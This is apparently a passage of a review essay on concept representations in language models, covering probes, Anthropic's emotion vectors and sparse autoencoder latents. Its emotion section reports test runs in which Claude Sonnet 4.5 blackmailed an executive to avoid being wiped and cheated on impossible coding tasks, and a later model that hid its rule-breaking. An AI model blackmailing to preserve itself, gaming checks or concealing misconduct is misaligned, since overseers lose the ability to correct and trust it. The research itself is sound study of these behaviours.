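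The measure cannot support that conclusion, because it includes nothing about how people represent the items. The human data only determine which items belong together, and the distances all come from the model. K-means reduces distortion, the second term of L, so its groups have an advantage over any categories not fitted to the model's vectors. The result mainly confirms that human categories differ from the k-means groups, which the boundary scores had already shown.

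*Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, by contrast, cites converging evidence that human categories are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Both claims could be true, because categories might be efficient for communication between people without minimising distances in a language model.

### Naming things from descriptions

A word with several meanings, such as "bat", is a poor guide to a concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *On the Tip of the Tongue* by using a reverse-dictionary task. The model reads a few descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description and an arrow. The researchers recorded the model's activation at the final arrow, just before it named the object.

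Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average activation was correct about 90% of the time across 15 models. In a control task, the models saw a word before the arrow instead of a description and only had to repeat it, and accuracy fell to between about 60% and 85%. Since the models are about to write the same word in both tasks, preparing to write it cannot explain the difference.

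The wording of the descriptions probably doesn't explain the result on its own, though it might have given the category away, as "a small very thin pancake" does for a crepe. Activations from the description, before the model reached the arrow, also gave worse results.

The researchers then fitted a separate probe for each of 3,645 yes-or-no properties, such as whether something lives under water. The average AUROC was about 0.96 with the reverse-dictionary activations. Activations from the repetition task also did relatively well, though they had been worse for categorisation. The researchers suggest that these activations encode fine distinctions but don't place members of a category close together.

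This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain more information than its similarity structure shows. It is weaker evidence about fine distinctions within a category, because many of the properties can be predicted from the category alone. A probe that recognised fish would do well on "lives under water" without distinguishing one fish from another. Scoring the probes only among members of the same category would remove this advantage.

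### Human-like structure in Llama 3 70B

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method, mainly using Llama 3 70B and descriptions of 1,854 objects. With 24 solved examples in the prompt, the model named 89% of the objects correctly. Categorizing objects by the model's activations put 91% in the right category, compared with 78% for static embeddings from FastText, an older system. The categories were fairly clear-cut because the researchers had excluded objects that belonged to more than one.

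The arrangement of the objects hardly depended on the examples in the prompt. In a representational similarity analysis, the similarities between objects with one example in the prompt correlated at 0.80 with those from a prompt containing 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. This is good evidence that the arrangement generalizes across prompts, though all the prompts used the same format.

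Two further tests concerned finer distinctions. In one, people had picked the odd one out of three objects. The model's similarities between objects predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and because people don't always agree with each other, the ceiling was about 68%. Predictions were worst when people had relied on colour, followed by texture and shape. A model trained only on text may learn these properties poorly.

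The other test used human ratings on 52 scales, such as the size or speed of animals. For each scale, the researchers subtracted the activation for the lowest-rated item from that for the highest (an ant from a whale, for size) and measured each item's position along the resulting direction. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and 0.80 after they removed the two extreme items.

This test compares members of the same category, so coarse differences between categories cannot explain the result. But the prompt asked for a rating on the scale, and the activation came from just before the answer, so it may largely encode the rating the model was about to give. The test therefore shows that the model can grade animals by size when asked, but not that size shapes its representation of animals at other times.

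### A distinction that similarity hides

A model can represent a fine distinction that a probe recovers perfectly but that barely affects the similarity between its vectors. In this invented example, the first number in each vector separates birds from furniture, the second reflects how common the word is, and the third reflects typicality.

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to "bird" | Typical bird? |
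|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (10, 6, 0.5) | 1.00 | |
| robin | (10, 4, 0.5) | 0.99 | Yes |
| penguin | (10, 2, −0.5) | 0.94 | No |
| ostrich | (10, −2, −0.5) | 0.74 | No |
| starling | (10, −4, 0.5) | 0.61 | Yes |
| chair | (−10, 4, 0.5) | −0.60 | |

The similarities separate the birds from the chair, so this model would pass a test of category boundaries. Among the birds, the similarities follow word frequency and have a rank correlation of 0 with typicality. Yet a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) ranks the four birds perfectly by typicality. Deleting the third number would change the birds' similarities by at most 0.005.

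Real activations have thousands of dimensions but often vary mainly along tens or hundreds of them. Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine because of this unevenness. The same problem affects k-means because it depends on distances.

A network can also rely on a distinction that contributes little to similarity. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. It learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for only about 5%. In representational similarity analysis, the network looked much like others that computed only the simple property.

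This makes it risky to infer from similarity alone that a category is missing. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B's representations of tweets with and without hate speech. The average distance between the two groups was only 1.012 times the average distance within them, versus 1.406 times for sentences about computer science and Shakespeare. They conclude that the distinction between the two groups of tweets collapses, but they did not fit a probe, which might have found it.

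### Reconciling the results

Shani and colleagues found very little fine structure, while Xu and colleagues found a great deal. Both tested Llama 3 70B, so the choice of model does not explain the difference, but their methods differed in almost every other respect.

| | Shani and colleagues | Xu and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A word, alone or in a neutral sentence | A description or question, after solved examples |
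| Layer | The input layer, or the layer with the best boundaries | The last layer but one |
| Test of boundaries | Groups found without labels | Nearest average of labelled categories |
| Test of finer structure | Similarity to the category, compared with typicality | Position between two extremes, compared with ratings of size, speed and so on |

Static embeddings put large models at a disadvantage. Llama models split the items into 2.2 tokens on average, and Shani and colleagues averaged the embeddings of those tokens. A model normally combines a word's tokens in its later layers, so this average may contain little information about the object. The researchers found no relation between the number of tokens and their results, but the contextual scores are still the fairer comparison.

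Those contextual scores are also low, at 0.02 for Llama 3 70B. The most likely remaining explanation is the difference between raw similarity and a direction chosen for a particular property. A neutral sentence also doesn't make a robin's typicality relevant, whereas a question about size makes size relevant.

However, the two studies tested different distinctions. Typicality depends on several properties, such as a bird's size, song and ability to fly. A model could represent each property but combine them differently than people do.

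Models' answers suggest that at least some of them can judge how typical an object is of its category. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the typicality of members of eight categories, such as fruits and vehicles. Its ratings correlated with human data at 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but only 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese. The Portuguese data came from children, which may partly explain the low correlation there. People's rankings also varied between languages, with average correlations from 0.25 to 0.71, so no single ranking can serve as the human standard.

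These correlations are far higher than most of those from similarity, but GPT-4o-mini is closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare its ratings with its activations. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested open models in Italian by comparing the probabilities of sentences that assign different members to a category. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the member that came to people's minds more readily, and its accuracy was almost 20% higher when the difference between the two members was large. Familiarity could explain some of this, because a common word makes a sentence more probable whether or not it names a typical member.

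Fitting a probe to human typicality ratings would test more directly whether the activations contain that grading. Rosch's 1975 dataset has only about 55 items per category, so a probe with thousands of weights could easily memorise the ratings. A better design would fit the probe to birds, furniture and vehicles, then test it on fruit, using typical and atypical members with equally common names. Success would show that the model represents typicality in a similar way across categories, even if raw similarity barely reflects it.

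## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Fear, anger and guilt are different emotions, but all three are unpleasant. A pattern in a model's activations that researchers label "afraid" might therefore respond only to fear or to anything unpleasant. In April 2026 Anthropic reported vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and interpreted each one as encoding the broad concept of that emotion, which the model applies in many contexts. This claim concerns both generality and grain, and the evidence for generality is more direct. Anthropic takes no position on whether the model feels anything.

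### From stories to vectors

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each of the 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of the same 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, speech and thoughts.

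The researchers then ran the stories through the same model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector is the average for its own stories minus the average for all the stories. Finally, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed from each vector the directions along which those activations varied most, taking enough directions to cover half of the variation. This made the readings less noisy but did not change the main findings.

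Like the directions for being tested, these vectors depend on what the researchers contrast. "Afraid" here means afraid compared with the average of the other emotions on the list. Using the same topics for every emotion keeps a vector from simply encoding a topic, but the events of the stories still differ. In a "desperate" story, a man's rent check has bounced, his phone is cut off and he is about to pawn his belongings. In a "calm" story, a canceled party gives a man time to finish his reports. The "desperate" vector could therefore partly encode having few options left.

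### Tests in other contexts

Anthropic first applied the vectors to large collections of ordinary documents and chatbot conversations. The passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the matching emotion. This shows that the vectors work outside the stories, but looking only at the strongest passages can't show how often a vector fails to activate when its emotion is present.

The next test used 12 user messages, each written to suggest one emotion without naming it. One user's dog has died (sad), another hears someone breaking in while their phone is almost dead (afraid), and a third has forgotten their mother's birthday (guilty). The researchers measured the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. Each message generally activated the matching vector. All 12 also activated the "loving" vector, which Anthropic links to the model's tendency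 to reply with empathy.

To rule out vocabulary as an explanation, the researchers also used prompts in which only a number changed, including the Tylenol doses that raised "afraid" and lowered "calm". In a second version of the Tylenol prompt, the user feels great, has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose even though the user sounded equally happy, so its activity depended on the situation rather than the user's mood.

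The second version also provides some evidence that number size isn't the explanation. At the digit, early layers showed no clear difference between "1" and "8". The difference grew in later layers and was largest at the colon before the reply. A vector that merely tracked the size of the number would probably have differed at the digit, although the model could pass the number along and use it later.

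Negation produced a similar change across layers. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion activated the emotion's vector about equally at the emotion word. By late layers, activation for the negated sentence had dropped almost to zero. Truth probes also handled "not" correctly only from the middle layers on. In both cases, an early-layer reading would make the category look cruder than it later becomes.

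### Whose emotion it is

In most of these prompts, the user's message and a suitable reply have a similar emotional tone. To separate the two, Anthropic wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. Vector activations at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon before the reply. Activations at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

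The vectors can also track which person feels which emotion. In 16 scenarios, one person felt one emotion, a second person felt another, and a later sentence mentioned both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

However, the model uses different directions for an emotion depending on whether the current speaker or the listener has it. The researchers generated dialogues between two speakers, choosing each speaker's emotion independently, and computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the listener's. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether that speaker was the human or the Assistant, and replacing both with generic characters made little difference. But these vectors were almost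 at right angles to those for the listener's emotion.

Steering confirmed that the two sets of vectors have different effects. Adding the vector for the speaker's own fear made the Assistant sound frightened, while the vector for the other person's fear made it offer reassurance. "Afraid" is therefore general across characters but not across roles in the conversation. The two sets still share a structure, in that emotions that are similar in one are also similar in the other.

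### The search for a lasting emotional state

The vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. A person who has had terrible news, by contrast, usually stays sad while discussing something else. Anthropic therefore looked for a probe that would detect a character's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the character did not show it.

The researchers created five kinds of scenario, each beginning with a description of a character's emotion. Depending on the scenario, the character then expressed the emotion, hid it, talked about a neutral topic, told a story about a different emotion or discussed someone else's feelings. A probe trained on all five kinds classified examples into 15 emotions, where chance accuracy is 6.7%. Its accuracy on held-out examples was 71 to 83% for four of the kinds and 39% for neutral topics.

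Despite these good scores, the probe responded only weakly to natural documents, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. Anthropic suspects that the probe had learned quirks of the training scenarios.

The design of the scenarios supports this suspicion. In the four kinds with high scores, a language model wrote the conversation knowing the character's hidden emotion, so traces of that emotion could have entered the wording. The neutral conversations already existed, so their wording could not contain such traces, and accuracy was about half as high. But the description before each neutral conversation still stated the emotion, and the model reading it could have carried that information forward. The held-out examples had both weaknesses too, so testing on them could not reveal either problem.

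Despite the failure, the model may still have a lasting representation of a character's emotion. Anthropic suggests that the representation may be nonlinear, or that the model may look up the emotion in earlier text when it needs it.

In a related search, the researchers looked for representations of hidden emotions but found a different category. They fitted vectors to dialogues in which a character felt one emotion but displayed another. The resulting "anger" vector was most active when people denied being angry or said everything was fine. Steering with the corresponding vector for sadness made a grieving character say "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." Anthropic calls these *emotion deflection* vectors because they encode the avoidance of an emotion, not the emotion itself.

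### Preferences and steering

To test whether the emotion vectors affect choices, Anthropic listed 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair, in both orders. Anthropic used these choices to score each activity with Elo, a chess rating system in which wins raise a player's score. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

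The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' activation while it read the description. The activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector.

To test causation, the researchers steered the model with each of 35 emotion vectors while it read the descriptions of half the activities, and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector had predicted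 preferences before steering.

The vectors clearly affect the model's choices, but they may do so by changing how the model interprets the activity. When asked to describe the fraud while steered with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, it described spreading happiness and did not mention fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model rating something other than the fraud.

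### Pleasantness as a rival explanation

Psychologists often describe emotions by their *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how intense they are). To see whether the vectors follow the same pattern, Anthropic used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

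The remaining 59% leaves plenty of room for finer distinctions, but a large share of the variation need not mean a large influence on behaviour. The vector v_e for an emotion e is the sum of two parts:

v_e = p_e·u + f_e

Here u is a direction for pleasantness, p_e is the emotion's position along it, and f_e is everything else. If the model's preferences depend only on u, steering with v_e changes them in proportion to p_e, whatever f_e contains. Vectors for pleasant emotions would predict higher preference and increase it, while those for unpleasant emotions would predict lower preference and reduce it. The correlation of 0.85 could therefore arise without any category finer than "pleasant".

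Anthropic's appendix supports this reading. Claude rated the pleasantness of each emotion word, and these ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well the emotion's vector predicted preference. The researchers conclude that pleasantness largely explains the link between the vectors and preference. This correlation accounts for about 58% of the variation, so finer categories may still contribute. Steering with f_e alone would show whether they do.

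The table sorts the main results by whether a pleasantness axis could produce them.

| Result | Could pleasantness alone produce it? |
|---|---|
| A larger dose raises "afraid" and lowers "calm" | Yes, an overdose is worse news |
| "Not feeling" an emotion stops activating its vector in later layers | Yes, if "not" cancels the pleasantness or unpleasantness |
| "Blissful" raises preference and "hostile" lowers it | Yes |
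| "Happy", "loving" and "calm" make the model more sycophantic, while "angry", "afraid" and "desperate" make it harsher | Yes |
| A dead dog activates "sad" and a break-in activates "afraid" | No, both events are unpleasant |
| After "He feels", each vector makes its own emotion word more likely and the others less likely | No |
| "Desperate" increases blackmail and "sad" reduces it | No |

Experiments on other models support the coarse explanation of the sycophancy result. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering along directions for pleasantness and arousal, without a vector for a particular emotion, was enough to change both sycophancy and refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models.

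Explaining the "He feels" result requires categories finer than pleasant and unpleasant, but these may only be categories of words. Steering with the "sad" vector made "angry" and "afraid" less likely, when it should have made them more likely if it acted through unpleasantness. However, when the researchers converted each vector directly into scores for output words, the matching words generally scored highly. Steering may therefore have produced the right word without affecting anything else the model does. The effect was also less specific after "I feel", where steering with "desperate" also made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely.

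### Emotions that are equally unpleasant

The clearest behavioural evidence of finer categories comes from a blackmail test. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns it will be wiped within minutes and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time in the scenario Anthropic examined most closely.

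| Vector, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail rate when added | Blackmail rate when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

A single axis from pleasant to unpleasant could explain these four figures, but it does not fit the results for the other vectors. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding "angry" increased it at low strength, but the rate fell with stronger steering, and at the highest strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat.

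The most informative comparison is between "desperate" and "nervous". Both emotions are unpleasant and tense, so they should differ little in pleasantness or arousal. Yet subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced blackmail, while subtracting the "nervous" vector increased it, apparently because the model had fewer doubts about what it was doing. The difference must come from something more specific in the vectors.

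The increases in blackmail are better evidence than the decreases. Blackmail requires a coherent plan, and almost any strong disturbance might disrupt one, which could explain why "happy" and "sad" both reduced it. Steering with unrelated vectors would show how much of the decrease comes from disruption. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses such controls, with directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow.

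In another test, the model had to write code to meet impossible requirements. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1, while steering with "calm" lowered it from about 65% to 10%. Subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" both led to cheating, but they were not equivalent. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model wrote in capitals and interrupted itself. In an example where they added "desperate", it cheated while sounding composed.

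### Replications in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine Claude's activations, so several have repeated the method on models with public weights. The closest replication of the geometry is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which used Gemma 2 27B before any chat training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories about the same 171 emotions.

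The first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variation, almost the same as in Claude. The first correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72. The second correlated with arousal at 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found emotions arranged by pleasantness and arousal in three other open models, using a different method.

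Much of this arrangement was already present in Gemma's static embeddings, where similar emotions were close together and the correlation with pleasantness was 0.48. Anthropic had expected simple embeddings to show a similar structure. The stories never name the emotion, but words such as "trembling" and "grinning" reveal it. A human-like map of emotions is therefore weak evidence that the model has context-sensitive emotion categories. The correlation with arousal depended more on later processing, rising from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the model.

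Hollowell also examined where the vectors were most active in ordinary text. At least 52% peaked on a token that could not express a concept by itself. When a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors can still be meaningful, because models often gather information at punctuation and other neutral tokens. But the passages with the strongest activations are harder to interpret, since a reader has to decide which part of the surrounding text caused the activation.

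In *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, the vectors for some near-synonyms pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.974 for "afraid" and "scared", 0.966 for "enraged" and "furious", and 0.946 for "happy" and "joyful". The 171 words therefore do not correspond to 171 clearly separate categories, although a small difference between two similar vectors could still matter. The first component, pleasantness, accounted for 32 to 39% of the variation in every layer tested. The second separated stubborn and vindictive emotions from peaceful ones, which is not quite the same as arousal.

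The tests with unnamed emotions and changing numbers also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Hong (2026) ran them in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, using a partly different list of 171 emotion words. In the 12 scenarios with unnamed emotions, the intended emotion's vector was the most active in 9. In the test with changing numbers, which covered four emotions on six prompts, 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction. Activations also predicted the model's preferences about as well as in Claude, with correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile".

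The steering results did not replicate in Llama. The "content" vector lowered preference scores by 4.6 points, the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7, and only 3 of 35 vectors had an effect in the expected direction. The correlation between prediction and steering was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong argues that the size of the correlation confirms a causal structure and attributes the reversed sign to Llama's safety training, which may make pleasant vectors suppress unsafe activities more than they promote others. But the reversed sign contradicts the original finding that pleasant vectors raise preference.

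Hong's experiment is not a strong refutation either, because Hong steered a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic had found that steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers. Repeating Hong's test in those layers would show whether Llama really differs from Claude.

The blackmail results are also inconclusive. In *Gemotions*, Gemma 4 31B blackmailed 86% of the time without steering, which left little room for an increase. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 89%, steering away from "calm" raised it to 91%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to 82%. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 trials per condition, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is slightly less than two standard errors. *Gemotions* did not steer with "nervous" or "sad", so it cannot show whether the finer distinctions in Claude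 also exist in Gemma.

### Categories outside the list

All these experiments begin with a list of human emotion words. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that such a list cannot reveal a category outside it. If the model represents something in a direction orthogonal to all 171 vectors, none of them will respond to it. A vector may also work only because it overlaps with another category. For example, the model might represent "an agent with few options under pressure", and the "desperate" vector might respond to this because people often call such situations desperate.

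The emotion deflection vectors show that the first possibility is real. Anthropic removed from them the directions that account for 99% of the variation among the original emotion vectors. The deflection vectors kept about 80% of their length and still responded to people avoiding an emotion. The original list had therefore missed most of a category closely related to emotion, which Anthropic found only by collecting a different kind of dialogue.

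For the second possibility, Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for unpleasant emotions reduced them, as did a vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait. Peiris suggests that "paranoid" and "perfectionist" both make the model treat the situation as calling for care. In another episode, activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model struggled with an impossible proof and fell once it found a trick. Activation of "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose, although the final proof was wrong.

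Peiris sees a conflict between vectors for unpleasant emotions that prevent destructive actions and a "desperate" vector that rises before cheating. This is a problem if emotions differ only along a single pleasantness axis, but separate emotion categories can have different effects, as "nervous" and "desperate" did on blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The incorrect proof is also compatible with emotion categories, because people can feel satisfied with a wrong answer. Peiris replies that explaining each result with a different emotion makes the theory hard to disprove.

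Peiris also writes that steering with "desperate" changed the model's tone but not its behaviour. In Anthropic's coding test, however, steering increased cheating, and the tone could stay calm. This is still compatible with Peiris's explanation, since adding a vector that overlaps with "few options left" could lead to cheating without producing emotional language.

New stories could separate the two explanations by varying emotion and situation independently. Some characters would be calm with no options left, and others would be desperate despite having several good ones. If the "desperate" vector responded to a lack of options, it would be active for the calm characters.

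Peiris proposes a test on existing data. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder latents to analyse episodes in which Claude Mythos Preview hid its own rule-breaking, but did not report the emotion vectors' activity. If the latents for concealment were active while the emotion vectors did not change, the emotion vectors would be missing an important part of the behaviour. This matters because Anthropic has suggested monitoring the vectors as an early warning of misconduct.

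Peiris also suggests measuring the cosine between the concealment latents and each emotion vector. For a latent that responds to risky code, the ten nearest emotion vectors had cosines of only about 0.13. But a latent can have a low cosine with every emotion vector and still lie within the space they span. For example, the sum of 64 perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.125 with each of them. A better measure would be how much of the latent remains after removing every direction that the emotion vectors span. Anthropic removed most of those directions from the deflection vectors.

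## Features found without labels

A probe can't reveal a category that nobody has thought to label, and neither can a list such as Anthropic's 171 emotions. Sparse autoencoders sort a model's activations without labels, and researchers name the resulting categories afterwards. But researchers still choose the autoencoder's size and training method, and these choices affect the grain of the categories it produces.

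### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a language model's activations from a large learned dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry, or latent, has a detector and a direction. For an activation x, the version used by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, computes

f_i = max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here f_i is the activity of latent i, w_i and b_i are the weights of its detector, d_i is its direction, b is a constant and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

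loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents so that most stay at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce it by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that a model represents many properties but only a few matter for any one token, so the shortest description of an activation is a list of those few. They name each latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

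An interpretable latent is only weak evidence for this hope. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Hewitt and Liang used random labels to expose a similar problem with probes.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

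Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model released in March 2024. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

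One of these latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activity of any latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of six languages (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek). It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

This is good evidence of generality, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a latent for bridges or for famous landmarks would also respond to all these inputs. Specificity and sensitivity need separate tests. A latent is *specific* to a category if it is active only when the category is present, and *sensitive* to it if it is active whenever the category is present.

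To test how specific the latent was, Templeton and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 cases in which it was active. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the description "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted each one, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (clean match). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

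The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the latent's name is misleading because the latent is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings if strong activations are rare. Templeton and colleagues argue that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest ones affect the model most. They also suggest that activation strength could reflect how central an example is, much as people's typicality ratings do. The latent's grain therefore depends on the activation threshold, ranging from "Golden Gate Bridge" at high activity to something closer to "landmark" at low activity.

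When the researchers fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a public version that was online for 24 hours. Steering gives some support to the view that the latent represents this bridge specifically, since amplifying a latent for landmarks in general should not single out one bridge. But the latent never reaches such high activation in ordinary use, so the result is little evidence of what weak activations do.

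### Changing one thing at a time

Templeton and colleagues tested the grain of two latents for computer code more directly. One was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typing errors. It was also active on code that divided by zero or passed an invalid value to a function, so it wasn't limited to misspellings. The researchers interpret it as detecting many kinds of coding error, though not necessarily all.

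The steering results fit this interpretation. Raising the latent's activity made the model produce an error message for correct code. When the code was faulty, lowering the activity far below zero made the model give the output the code would have produced without the fault.

The other latent was active on the name of a function that added two numbers. When the researchers redefined the function to multiply but kept its name, the latent became inactive, so it must have depended on what the function did. It was also active on a function that didn't add anything itself but called one that did. When the researchers activated the latent artificially, the model gave 3, the sum, as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

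Like the crossed designs for probes, these tests hold the wording fixed and change the property of interest. They are better evidence of grain than a list of texts that strongly activate the latent, because such a list can't show what the latent doesn't respond to.

### How often a latent misses its category

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the researcher needs a fair sample of texts in which the category is present. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity for many latents at once.

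In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test of how reliably a latent activates on similar text. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones, without telling it what the latent was supposed to represent. The latent's sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated it. Leaving out a description matters because a latent for algebra would look insensitive if it were tested on passages written to fit the description "mathematics".

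They applied this test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 probably scored low by chance. A latent that would respond to 70% of suitable passages has about a 15% chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten, but only about a 0.2% chance of responding to two or fewer, so bad luck can't easily explain the 23.

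Raters judged the generated passages without knowing where they came from. They found 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that really had activated it. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents, not from poor imitations.

Most latents in the sample did well, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the latents they drew from this dictionary, because those latents were too rare or often stopped responding when a passage was shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of autoencoder they compared. A larger dictionary gives a more detailed list of categories, but its latents are, on average, less reliable detectors of the categories they seem to represent.

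A missing latent is also weak evidence that the model lacks a category. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. They estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents.

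### One latent becomes three

A latent may miss examples because it represents a narrower category than its name suggests. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe such a case in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same one-layer language model and looked for latents that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

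The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, none of which responded to all base64 text. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings. The strings that activated it most strongly contained ordinary text, while those for the other two did not. A dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

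The finer distinctions affect the model's predictions. All three latents made further base64 text more likely, but the latent for digits raised the probability of another digit much less. This prediction is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The model therefore makes a distinction within base64 that the smallest dictionary does not capture.

Splitting also occurs in much larger models. A San Francisco latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, which had 1 million latents, corresponded to two latents in the next dictionary and eleven in the largest. The smallest dictionary also had a latent for popular tourist attractions, which responded to both the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower. A researcher who used only that dictionary might have concluded that the model categorized the bridge as a famous landmark.

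Bricken and colleagues suggested that an unlimited dictionary would eventually reveal a fixed set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give coarser summaries of it. If so, a researcher could in principle find the model's finest categories by making the dictionary large enough. But in their own results, some latents in a smaller dictionary both split and merged to form those in a larger one, which is a more complicated pattern than repeated division.

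### Unique, complete and atomic

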